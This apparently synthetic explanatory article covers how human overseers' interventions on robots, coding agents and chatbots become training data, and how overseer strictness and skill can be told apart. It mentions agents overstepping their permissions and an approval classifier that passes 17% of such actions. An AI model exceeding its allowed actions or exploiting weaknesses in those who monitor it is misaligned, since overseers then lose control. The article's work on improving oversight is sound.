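# Overseers with different intervention thresholds and how to pool their corrections

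## How corrections become data, and why the corrector matters

An overseer is a person who watches, reviews or rates what an AI system does and can correct it. An operator may take control of a robot arm that is about to drop a cup. A programmer may refuse to let a coding agent delete a directory. A reviewer may flag a chatbot's answer or give it a low score. All of these acts count here as interventions. Developers keep records of interventions and often of silences, the moments when an overseer could have intervened but did not. They use both to train the next version of the system or to measure how well the current one performs.

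Overseers differ in how bad something must be before they act. When a robot is holding a cup, one operator may take the controls at the first wobble, while another waits until the cup is slipping. If a developer pools their corrections without recording who made each one, a difference between the two operators can look like a difference between two robots.

### Takeovers, refusals and ratings

Many methods for learning from human takeovers of a robot build on HG-DAgger, a 2019 procedure in which the human supervisor alone decides when to take control and when to give it back. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) collected such data from eight people, who each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned. Participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, and each decided for themselves how much progress was enough.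 The team logged about 200,000 steps of robot motion, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

Methods differ in how they use a takeover. HG-DAgger trains the robot to imitate what the human did. RLIF penalises the states just before the takeover, on the assumption that something there must have gone wrong. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), Sirius treats a takeover as both a corrective example and evidence of how far the human trusted the robot, and reweights the data to match. An operator who takes over early therefore supplies more of the examples under imitation, but causes more penalties under RLIF, some of them for lapses that a colleague would have let pass.

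The usual record makes it hard to identify such an operator afterwards. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system for training up to 96 robots. Before the robots began to learn from their own runs, human operators corrected them in an HG-DAgger stage. The system stored each successful run whole and marked every frame to show whether the action came from the policy (the robot's learned controller) or from a human, but the mark did not show which human. Training used only windows, typically one second long, in which a human supplied every action. It skipped the first moments after each switch of control, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the arm, and updated a single policy for all the robots.

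*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends keeping the autonomous, corrected and resumed segments of each run, what triggered the takeover, the actions the robot proposed and the ones it executed, and the outcome. It does not list the operator's identity, although the operator affects both when a takeover starts and when it ends. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that the moment of handing back control depends on the operator's judgement and button timing, so an operator who hands back late leaves extra material in the training data that the robot did not need.

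Researchers also score robots by how much a human has to take over. On a task in which two robot arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Teegavarapu and colleagues reported that the human was in control for 18.1% of training steps with their method and 25.2% with a rival one. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer interventions need not mean improvement if failures rise at the same time. A different operator could also change the figure, even if the robot stayed the same.

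Refusals are recorded differently. Coding agents such as Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can stop before an action and ask the user for permission. According to Anthropic, the log entry for such a decision contains the name of the tool, "accept" or "reject", and whether the decision came from the user or from something automatic, such as a configuration setting. If an organisation switches on monitoring, the entry also includes a user identifier, so the record often shows who the overseer was. But in some sessions the agent works under a shared organisational identity, and Anthropic tells administrators not to rely on the user fields there.

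The record is more likely to lack the case being judged. By default, the monitoring data omit the text of the user's request and the command's details, and a refused action never runs, so it leaves no result to inspect. The reason for the refusal is also missing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They concluded that tools should distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach, which a bare "reject" does not.

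Some systems already learn from these decisions. Salerno and colleagues cite Hedwig, which draws guidelines from a developer's past decisions and feedback and uses them to adjust when the agent should ask again. Refusals can also be used to test a system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The company tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, each either refused by an employee or flagged afterwards. The classifier let 17% of them through. An action that every employee tolerated and nobody flagged later could not enter the test, so the 17% depends partly on what those employees objected to.

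Ratings are the most familiar kind of correction for chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model toward the kind of answer the annotators preferred. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, observe that standard training treats a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-zero vote. One dataset they used, MultiPref, identifies its 227 annotators, but another, HelpSteer2, leaves identities out, as they note many open preference datasets do. For HelpSteer2, they treated each position in the list of annotations as if it were a person. The six positions did differ (three had higher average scores), but there is no guarantee that each one corresponds to a single person.

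Choosing between two answers partly protects the data from differences in rater strictness. A rater who scores everything one point lower than her colleagues still prefers the same answer, because both answers lose the same point. But with flags and single scores, a harsh rater and a bad answer can produce the same entry, and the harshness does not average out like random error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws on earlier research to make the same general point, that labels often reflect the annotators as well as the items and that this variation has structure.

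### Badness, thresholds and the logistic curve

To separate the overseer from the case, it helps to give each a number. Every case (a stretch of robot motion, a requested action, an answer) has a badness *b*. Every overseer has a threshold *t*, on the same scale. Nobody observes either number directly. The working assumption is that the chance of an intervention depends on how far the badness lies above the threshold:

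chance of intervention = logistic(*b* − *t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* − *t*))

An overseer's threshold is the level of badness at which the logistic curve gives them a 50% chance of stepping in. The chance rises to 73% one unit above the threshold, 88% at two units and 95% at three, and falls to 27% one unit below it, 12% at two and 5% at three. Because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, strictness matters most for borderline cases and hardly at all for cases that are plainly fine or plainly terrible.

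The curve follows from a simpler rule about odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 73% chance means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Each extra unit of badness multiplies the odds of intervention by *e*, about 2.7, and each extra unit of threshold divides them by *e*. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition and division into subtraction, so the logit of an intervention is badness minus threshold, or *b* − *t*.

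An overseer with a low *t* is strict, because she intervenes even when badness is low. Psychometrics usually calls strictness "severity", but the word can mislead. *Rating the Raters* (2026) places raters and hateful comments on one logit scale, where a rater with higher "severity" has a higher threshold and flags fewer comments, so the raters it calls severe are lenient in the sense used here. Only the difference between *b* and *t* affects the predictions. Adding 5 to every badness and every threshold leaves them unchanged, so the zero point is a convention.

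Robotics researchers already use thresholds, though cruder ones. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the human's decision to take over as a limit on the robot's error. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted a model to their eight participants in which the human intervenes with one probability when recent progress falls below a cut-off and with another when it does not. They used one set of values for all participants and tasks because they wanted a general model of a human supervisor that would carry over to new tasks. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a shared cut-off cannot represent differences in patience between participants. The logistic model makes the probability of intervention change gradually instead of in a single step, and gives each overseer her own threshold.

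### Two equally good assistants

Suppose a company compares two assistants, A and B, that are in fact equally good. Every case from either one has *b* = 0. Two overseers do the reviewing. The strict one has *t* = −1 and so intervenes on 73% of what she sees. The lenient one has *t* = 1 and intervenes on 27%. The strict overseer happens to review 80% of A's cases and only 20% of B's, perhaps because A came out first in her office. With 1,000 cases for each assistant, the expected counts are these:

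| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict overseer | 585 interventions in 800 cases (73%) | 146 in 200 (73%) |
| Lenient overseer | 54 in 200 (27%) | 215 in 800 (27%) |
| Pooled | 639 in 1,000 (64%) | 361 in 1,000 (36%) |

The bottom row alone makes A look much worse than B. An analyst who assumed that every overseer had a threshold of zero would estimate A's badness at about 0.57 and B's at about −0.57, a gap of more than one logit between two identical products. The upper rows show no gap, but reading them requires knowing who made each intervention.

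The false gap is the product of two differences. The strict overseer's share of the cases differs by 60 percentage points between A and B, and the two overseers' intervention rates differ by 46 points. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.46 gives about 0.28, the gap between 64% and 36%. If either difference were zero, there would be no gap. The size of the gap does not depend on the number of cases.

Collecting more of the same data does not help. The usual 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 14 to 41 points with 100 cases per assistant, and from about 26 to 29 with 10,000. The true difference is zero, so both intervals are wrong, and the larger study excludes the true value with far more confidence. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) make this argument about leaderboards judged by language models in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. They write that more comparisons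 narrow the interval around a biased estimate, and that a model that draws a lenient judge can outrank one that draws a strict judge. They also simulated tournaments among 30 models. In several designs that exposed the models unevenly, simple averaging stopped improving well short of the true ranking, even at the largest sample sizes they tried.

Random assignment addresses the first of the two differences. If a coin toss decides which overseer reviews each case, the strict one gets about half of A's cases and half of B's, and both assistants come out near 50%. Chance still leaves some imbalance, which typically shifts the gap between the assistants by about 3 points with 100 cases each and by about a third of a point with 10,000. Unlike the error in the original design, this error shrinks as data accumulate.

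Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the 50% still depends on who the overseers are. If a second lenient overseer replaced the strict one, both assistants' figures would drop to 27%. Random assignment is also often impractical, since a programmer oversees the agent working on her own task, and a robot operator usually stands near the robot.

The same confusion affects training. Suppose A tends to write long answers and B short ones. A model trained to predict interventions from the pooled record, with no field for the overseer, will associate long answers with more interventions and score those answers lower. An assistant trained against that score will learn to be brief, although neither overseer objected to length.

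Keeping the overseer's name and comparing like with like works in the table because the example supplies things that real data do not. It assumes each overseer has a fixed threshold. A real person who intervenes often may be strict or may be bad at telling good cases from bad, and may be stricter on some days than on others. The first step is therefore to define a threshold and decide whether one number can describe a person. The example also supplies the values of *b* and *t*. In practice, these have to be estimated from interventions and silences, and even the silences are hard to interpret. The two sets of values affect the data only through their difference, and if the strict overseer had seen only A and the lenient one only B, no analysis of those records could have recovered them.

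When both overseers judge the same case and disagree, the developer has to combine their verdicts, and a majority vote is only one way to do it. The developer also has to decide whether to adjust for strictness at all. The two assistants in the example are equally good by assumption, but a company can't assume that about its real products. Its strict overseer may be objecting to something that her lenient colleague has learned to tolerate.

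## Strictness and skill are different things

An overseer who intervenes often may be strict or may be poor at telling bad cases from acceptable ones. A developer can use an instruction to change how strict an overseer is, but one who judges cases poorly needs training, more time or a better view of the case. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, describes strictness and skill with separate numbers.

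### A noisy signal and a cut-off

Suppose every case is either bad or acceptable, but the overseer can't observe which. She has only an impression of how bad it is, called the signal. The signal is noisy, so a file deletion may look more or less dangerous than it is. She intervenes whenever the signal exceeds a cut-off.

An overseer scores a hit when she intervenes on a bad case, a miss when she stays silent on a bad case, and a false alarm when she intervenes on an acceptable case. Her hit rate is the share of bad cases on which she intervenes, and her false-alarm rate is the same share for acceptable cases.

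In the standard version of the theory, signals from acceptable cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Signals from bad cases follow a distribution of the same shape, with its mean at *d′* (pronounced "d prime"). This distance between the two means is the overseer's sensitivity, or skill. At *d′* = 0, bad and acceptable cases look the same to her. At *d′* = 1 the two distributions overlap heavily, and at *d′* = 2 much less. Write Φ(*y*) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *y*. An overseer with cut-off *x* then has

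hit rate = Φ(*d′* − *x*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*x*)

Let *z* be the inverse of Φ, which turns a rate back into a position on the signal scale. Subtracting one position from the other makes the cut-off disappear:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

For example, an overseer who intervenes on 81% of bad cases and 13% of acceptable ones has a *d′* of 0.87 + 1.13, or 2.

Lowering the cut-off raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. With *d′* = 2, an overseer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate catches 64% of bad cases, and one who accepts 30% catches 93%. With *d′* = 1, they catch 26% and 68%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. An overseer moves up along her curve when she becomes stricter, but she needs more skill to reach a higher curve.

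If the signal is the badness of the case plus some noise, an overseer intervenes half the time when the badness equals her cut-off, so her cut-off is her threshold *t*. The noise determines how steeply her chance of intervening rises around that point. The formula logistic(*b* − *t*) assumes the same steepness for every overseer, as does the Rasch model, the simplest of the psychometric rater models.

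An intervention rate mixes the cut-off and the sensitivity together. The three overseers below each review 1,000 cases, of which 100 are bad, and each intervenes 198 times:

| Sensitivity | Cut-off | Bad cases caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d′* = 2 | 1.13 | 81 | 117 |
| *d′* = 1 | 0.98 | 51 | 147 |
| *d′* = 0 | 0.85 | 20 | 178 |

The last overseer intervenes no more accurately than chance. Counting interventions alone would not distinguish her from the other two. To tell the three apart, an analyst has to know which cases were bad.

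Researchers can arrange this by planting the errors themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did so with five language models acting as overseers. Each model had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or violated exactly one, and customer reviews that exposed the violation were always on screen. The team varied how much the recommending assistant said about its own checking, from nothing to a detailed walkthrough. Across that range, the overseers' accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because they rejected more good recommendations. Their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, while they still caught at least 99% of the errors. Their sensitivity did not fall (*d′* was 2.4 at the start and 2.7 at the end), but their cut-off moved toward rejection.

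Because the overseers caught nearly every error, the estimate of *d′* depends heavily on a statistical correction for extreme rates and is less certain than the finding that false alarms rose. The overseers were also models, and Chen and colleagues did not compare them with people. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same framework for people who oversee AI, and extend it from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. They point out that the analyst must then choose a standard of fairness. The analyst can't count hits or false alarms without one, and an overseer who applies a different standard will look unskilled.

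### The best cut-off depends on skill

So far the cut-off has been a free choice. If errors cause harm, one cut-off is best, and which one depends on the overseer's skill. In *"Utilizing" signal detection theory*, Lynn and Barrett (2014) present this use of the theory as a model of good decisions under uncertainty, and not only a way to analyse past decisions.

On receiving a signal *x*, the overseer can compare the expected losses from staying silent and from intervening. The expected loss from silence is the probability that the case is bad times the loss from a miss. The expected loss from intervening is the probability that the case is acceptable times the loss from a false alarm. She should intervene when silence has the higher expected loss.

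By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is bad, given the signal, equal the odds before she saw it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often bad cases produce that signal than acceptable cases do. She should therefore intervene when the likelihood ratio exceeds

*B* = (odds that a case is acceptable) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

For two normal distributions that lie *d′* apart, the likelihood ratio at *x* is e^(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Setting this equal to *B*, taking logarithms and dividing by *d′* gives the best cut-off:

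*x* = *d′*/2 + ln(*B*)/*d′*

The term *d′*/2 is the midpoint between the two distributions. The other term shifts the cut-off from there to account for how common bad cases are and how serious each error is. Skill appears in both terms, so two overseers with identical values should use different cut-offs if their skill differs.

Suppose 10% of cases are bad and a miss is seven times as costly as a false alarm. The odds that a case is acceptable are 9 to 1, so *B* is 9/7 and its logarithm is about 0.25. Two overseers who accept these costs, and who each choose the best cut-off for their own skill, get these results:

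| | *d′* = 2 | *d′* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Hit rate | 81% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 13% | 23% |
| Share of all cases with an intervention | 20% | 26% |
| Share of all cases that are misses | 1.9% | 4.0% |

The less skilled overseer intervenes more and still misses twice as much. Her intervention rate alone would make her look stricter, although the two overseers agree on how bad each kind of error is.

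Suppose bad cases lie two units of badness above acceptable ones, and the less skilled overseer's signal has twice as much noise as her colleague's. In these units, her cut-off is 1.50 and her colleague's is 1.13, so she is the more lenient of the two. She still intervenes more often because the noise carries many acceptable cases over her cut-off. Under a model that assumed equal steepness for both, her higher rate would imply a lower threshold, and the two overseers would be ranked by strictness in the wrong order.

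Low skill can raise or lower the intervention rate. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, *B* would be 9. The overseer with *d′* = 2 should then intervene on about 6% of cases, and the one with *d′* = 1 on fewer than 1%, because her signal is almost never convincing enough to justify risking a false alarm. Even if misses were seven times as bad as false alarms, an overseer with a *d′* of only 0.25 should intervene on less than 14% of cases. So a high or low intervention rate does not by itself show how skilled an overseer is.

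### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

The example assumes that people adapt their cut-offs to their skill, and a large study of doctors suggests that something like this happens. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, started with 5.5 million chest X-rays taken in US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments between 1999 and 2015. After exclusions, they analysed about 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. A pneumonia diagnosis corresponds to an intervention, and sending the patient home undiagnosed to silence.

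Hospitals usually gave each X-ray to whichever radiologist was available, so within a given place and time, the choice of radiologist was close to random. Chan and colleagues checked this using many patient characteristics, including age, vital signs and earlier illnesses. These strongly predicted whether a patient received a diagnosis, but only very weakly predicted whether the patient's radiologist was one who diagnosed often. Some imbalance remained, so the team repeated the main analysis in 44 of the 104 hospital units, where patients' ages did not differ significantly between radiologists. The main result was slightly stronger there.

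Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more cases, with about 29 more misses for every 100 extra diagnoses. If all the radiologists were equally skilled, they would be on the same ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases. Each extra diagnosis could prevent at most one miss, so 100 extra diagnoses would go with between 0 and 100 fewer misses. Differences in strictness alone can't produce the observed pattern, so the radiologists who diagnosed more must, on the whole, have been worse at reading the X-rays.

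The team had to separate skill from preference without reliable data on false alarms, because once a patient takes antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia. They could observe misses, since an untreated patient with pneumonia tends to come back. They counted a miss when an undiagnosed patient received a pneumonia diagnosis within the next ten days. This gives each radiologist a diagnosis rate and a miss rate, both as shares of all that radiologist's patients.

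If patients are assigned at random, every radiologist's patients include the same proportion with pneumonia, which the study's model puts at 5.1%. Each radiologist's hit rate and false alarms can then be calculated from the share of patients they diagnose and the share whose pneumonia they miss. Suppose one radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 9% of her patients and misses it in another 0.5%. She must have correctly diagnosed 5.1 − 0.5 = 4.6% of her patients, so her hit rate is 4.6/5.1, or 90%, and the other 4.4% she diagnosed are false alarms. A colleague who diagnoses 12% and misses 1.5% has correctly diagnosed only 3.6%, so his hit rate is 71% and his false alarms come to 8.4% of patients. He catches fewer cases and raises more false alarms, so no change of cut-off could make their results match.

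We can sometimes tell which of two radiologists is more skilled without knowing how common pneumonia is. A radiologist with both a higher diagnosis rate and a higher miss rate than a colleague must be less skilled, provided it makes sense to rank the two at all. If her diagnosis rate is higher but her miss rate is lower by more than the difference in diagnosis rates, she must be more skilled. In cases between these two, we can't tell from the data who is more skilled.

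To estimate each radiologist's skill and preference, the study assumes that the patient's condition and the radiologist's signal follow a joint normal distribution. Each combination of hit rate and false-alarm rate then lies on exactly one ROC curve, which identifies the radiologist's skill. The slope of the curve at that point is the number of extra hits the radiologist could have had for each extra false alarm. A radiologist who stops there must consider that trade roughly break-even, so the slope identifies the preference. The preference estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curves much more than the ranking does.

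The estimates imply that the average radiologist treated a miss as 6.7 times as costly as an unnecessary diagnosis, with a range from 5.6 at the 10th percentile to 7.9 at the 90th. Skill, which the study measures as the correlation between the radiologist's signal and the patient's condition, ran from 0.76 to 0.93 between the same percentiles. In simulations, giving everyone the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same preferences reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on misses. (The percentages don't add up to 100 because the two simulations are separate.)

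"Skill" and "preference" are broad labels here. More skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports, so part of the measured skill may be effort, and some may be how clearly a radiologist communicates with the treating doctor. "Preference" also includes mistakes about oneself. A radiologist who overrates her own accuracy will choose a cut-off that doesn't suit her, and in the data she looks the same as a colleague with different values.

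A much smaller study, *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026), found low skill and a readiness to intervene in the same people. It compared six examiners who judged scans of a salivary gland. Their *d′* ranged from 0.83 to 2.52, and the two with the lowest values were the only two whose cut-offs leaned toward calling a case malignant. Six examiners are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits what the radiologists did.

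### Should every overseer intervene at the same rate?

A developer who finds one overseer intervening on 20% of cases and another on 26% may want both to intervene at the same rate. The developer might reason that the overseers see similar cases, so the difference must come from their cut-offs. A cut-off expresses how much someone minds a miss compared with a false alarm, and the developer might think the training data should reflect one set of values.

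Random assignment can give both overseers similar cases, but a difference in how often they intervene doesn't have to come from their cut-offs, because their skill may differ too. In the worked example, the two overseers have different cut-offs, but the noise in their signals also differs, and the one who intervenes more has the *higher* cut-off on the badness scale. Radiologists who diagnose more cases also tend to miss more, which differences in cut-offs alone can't explain.

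An analyst also can't infer an overseer's values from her cut-off alone. The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is, how often bad cases occur, and *d′*, so the analyst needs to know the last two to work out how bad the overseer considers each error. Even then, the inference works only if the overseer has judged her own skill correctly.

It is often reasonable to want overseers to share a single set of values, but sharing values doesn't lead to a single rate. Both overseers in the example already hold the same values, and the rates that serve those values are 20% and 26%.

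In the example, equal intervention rates would not do much harm. With a false alarm counted as 1 and a miss as 7, the less skilled overseer's weighted errors total 485 per 1,000 cases at her own best cut-off. If the developer makes her intervene as rarely as her colleague, her false alarms fall from 204 to 147 but her misses rise from 40 to 49, and the weighted total rises to about 492. Training that raised her *d′* from 1 to 1.5 would reduce the total to about 358.

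The radiologist study reached a similar result. Chan and colleagues simulated several policies on a scale where 0 is current practice and 1 is a world without errors. Imposing the best common threshold on everyone, which in their model also equalises diagnosis rates, scored −0.002, with a standard error of 0.015. Letting the threshold vary with skill scored 0.004. Raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile scored 0.059, and having two radiologists read each X-ray and combine their signals scored 0.348, though that figure assumes that their errors are independent. The researchers' summary for a general audience, *The role of diagnostic skill* in Microeconomic Insights, states that a fixed threshold would lead to worse outcomes, but the estimate is too close to zero to support that. The simulations suggest that improving skill would achieve far more than equalising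 diagnosis rates, which would have almost no effect.

Equalising thresholds makes more sense when overseers are about equally skilled and differ mainly in how they weigh errors, or when the whole group's values are far from the developer's. In the radiologist simulations, a common threshold beat the training policy only when the planner weighed errors very differently than the radiologists did.

Adjusting the data afterwards instead, for instance by giving less weight to each flag from an overseer who flags a lot, has the same weakness. In the example, 41% of the skilled overseer's interventions are on bad cases, compared with 23% of her colleague's. Adjusting both to the same average rate would not change either figure, and a system trained on the flags would still learn from a noisier set of corrections. Weighting each verdict by the overseer's hit and false-alarm rates addresses this more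 directly, but it requires estimates of those rates.

### What the method needs from oversight records

Chan and colleagues list three conditions for using their approach elsewhere. Cases must reach decision-makers almost at random, the decision-makers must be trying to match their decisions to some underlying fact, and evidence of that fact must eventually appear after at least one of the two possible decisions. The records must also identify who made each decision.

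Nobody appears to have counted how many oversight datasets meet these conditions. The common kinds of record each seem to fall short somewhere.

Data on refusals by users of coding agents are structured much like the X-ray data. When a user refuses an action, we can't observe whether it would have done harm, but an approved action may cause visible damage later. Records sometimes include such evidence, as with the actions flagged afterwards in Anthropic's test set. But programmers aren't assigned cases at random, so one who refuses often may be working on a riskier project. Damage from an approved action may also go unnoticed for months or never be traced to it.

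If an overseer doesn't intervene and the robot drops a cup, the developer can see that the overseer missed an error. After a takeover, the developer can't see what the robot would have done on its own without restoring the same moment in a simulator and letting it continue. Randomly assigning operators is feasible mainly where they supervise a fleet of robots remotely.

Random assignment is easy for chatbot ratings because a company can send any answer to any reviewer. Finding out whether the reviewer was right is harder. The company can later check a date or run a program, but no later event will show whether an answer was too blunt. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) describes the general problem that judging the quality of someone's decisions is difficult, and sometimes impossible, when the results of the options they didn't choose stay hidden.

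A developer who can't wait for outcomes can mix in anchor cases, whose correct verdicts are settled in advance, and count hits and false alarms on those. The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. In the experiment with restaurant recommendations, the overseers could always see the evidence and caught almost every error, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would catch an error that a person or system had hidden.

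## Estimating each overseer's severity with rater models

A developer who has neither later outcomes nor anchor cases can still estimate severity from the overseers' verdicts. If one overseer refuses an action that another allows, their disagreement is evidence of how strict each is, regardless of who is right. Psychometricians have used such disagreements for decades to estimate how harshly examiners mark. Their models need no answer key, but the simplest ones assume that all raters are equally skilled.

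### The many-facet Rasch model

John Michael Linacre published the many-facet Rasch model in 1989, extending Georg Rasch's model of right and wrong test answers. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) gives essays, science projects and artistic skills as examples of work whose score depends on a judge. The facets are the things that can raise or lower a score, such as the work, the criterion and the rater. Winsteps, Linacre's software company, says in its *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* that the model treats each rater as an independent expert with her own leniency, not as a scoring machine.

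Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the model to AI outputs in this form:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ*ₙ − *δ*ᵢ − *ρ*ⱼ − *τ*ⱼₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability that rater *j* gives output *n* a score of *k* on criterion *i*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. On the right, *θ*ₙ is the quality of the output, *δ*ᵢ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and *ρ*ⱼ is the rater's severity. The category threshold *τ*ⱼₖ is the extra difficulty of getting from *k* − 1 to *k* with that rater. All four terms are in logits, and a rater's severity has the same effect at every step of the scale.

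A refusal or a flag has only two possible outcomes. Score a pass as 1 and an intervention as 0. There is now a single step, so the category threshold merges into the severity, and the log-odds of a pass are *θ* − *δ* − *ρ*. The odds of an intervention are the inverse, which reverses every sign:

logit of an intervention = (*δ* − *θ*) + *ρ* = *b* − *t*

Badness *b* is therefore *δ* − *θ*, and the overseer's threshold *t* is her severity with the sign reversed.

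Severity lowers all of a rater's scores. Raters can also show centrality, the overuse of the middle of the scale, or extremity, the overuse of its ends. Both show up in the distance between a rater's category thresholds. Suppose two equally severe raters score outputs from 1 to 3, and one output sits exactly in the middle of the scale for both. A rater with thresholds at −2 and 2 gives it the middle score 79% of the time, and one with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 does so 45% of the time. If the output were one logit better, the rater with the wider spacing would still give it the middle score 71% of the time, while the other would most often give it the top score.

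Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate centrality. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, compared several ways of detecting it. One that worked well was the standard deviation of a rater's category thresholds, where a large value indicates centrality and a small one extremity. In earlier work they summarise, adjusting for centrality as well as severity moved examinees by an average of about five places in the ranking for a writing test and three for a speaking test.

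Raters can also be harsh at only one step between score categories. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* examines severity that differs from one score category to the next, and finds that ignoring it biases the estimate of overall severity. Yes/no records have only one step, so neither centrality nor one-step harshness can appear in them, and severity is the only rater effect that the basic model can estimate.

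### An estimation by hand

Suppose two overseers, Mara and Jon, review the same 100 actions by a coding agent, without consulting each other:

| | Jon intervenes | Jon stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Mara intervenes | 20 | 30 |
| Mara stays silent | 10 | 40 |

For an action of badness *b*, Mara's odds of intervening are e^(*b* − *t*_Mara) and Jon's are e^(*b* − *t*_Jon). Now compare the chance that only Mara intervenes with the chance that only Jon does. The ratio of the two equals her odds divided by his:

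e^(*b* − *t*_Mara) / e^(*b* − *t*_Jon) = e^(*t*_Jon − *t*_Mara)

The badness of the actions cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the two thresholds. In the table the ratio is 30 to 10, or 3, so Jon's threshold is ln(3) = 1.10 logits above Mara's. If we set the average threshold to zero, Mara's is −0.55 and Jon's is 0.55.

The 60 actions on which the overseers agreed don't affect this estimate. It is based on their 40 disagreements, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.38 to 1.81.

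With more overseers, a computer program estimates the values. According to Winsteps, the best-fitting values are those at which every expected total matches the observed one. The program starts from a guess, calculates the expected number of interventions by each overseer and on each case, adjusts the values and repeats. Without a correction, this procedure gives the wrong answer when each case has only two verdicts. In the example, it gives a gap of 2.20 logits, exactly twice the right answer, because it estimates a separate badness for each action from just two verdicts. Analysts can avoid the error by making the badness cancel, as above, or by assuming that it follows some distribution across cases.

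The thresholds let us compare work that only one of the two overseers has seen. Suppose Mara then reviews 200 actions by agent C and intervenes on half of them, while Jon reviews 200 by agent D and intervenes on 35%. The raw gap is 15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 25, so C looks clearly worse. For simplicity, assume that all of an agent's actions are equally bad. C's badness is Mara's threshold plus the logit of 50%, or −0.55 + 0 = −0.55. D's is Jon's threshold plus the logit of 35%, or 0.55 − 0.62 = −0.07. After adjusting for the thresholds, D looks worse by 0.48 logits.

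But the interval around that figure runs from −0.34 to 1.30, so the data don't show which agent is worse. About three quarters of the variance comes from the 40 disagreements between Mara and Jon. The adjustment makes the conclusion uncertain, which is an improvement because the earlier confidence came from ignoring the difference between the two overseers.

### How far apart raters are

Differences in severity can be large even among professionals. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, studied 29 people who marked essays for a German exam taken by foreign university applicants. All were experienced teachers whom the exam's organisers had trained, certified and monitored. Their severities still spanned 4.26 logits, about a third of the range of the candidates' ability. In the yes/no model, a gap that size would mean the strictest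 overseer intervened 99% of the time in a case where the most lenient did so half the time. Eckes quotes advice to accept such differences. On that view, training should make each rater self-consistent, and a statistical model can then compensate for the stable differences between raters.

Language models that act as judges also differ in severity. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, had ten language models and two certified examiners score 120 pieces of writing by 30 students of Chinese. On overall scores, the models' severities spanned 1.62 logits, from ChatGPT 3.5 at −0.37 to Gemini 2.0 at 1.25, while the two examiners were 0.61 apart. A model's severity also depended on the criterion. For example, DeepSeek V3 was lenient about whether the student had completed the task (−0.30) but severe about the student's language (0.54).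 The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), warns against ranking the models on such a small sample, and newer models have since replaced them. A larger study by Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that 12 model judges differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in their average scores for the same 977 Portuguese essays. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who checked only correlations would have missed these differences in severity. An update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points.

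### The assumption of equal skill

The basic model gives every overseer a curve of the same steepness. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) puts this as an assumption that all judges are competent, even if some pass more candidates than others. To see what happens when it fails, give each overseer a slope *a*:

logit of an intervention = *a*(*b* − *t*)

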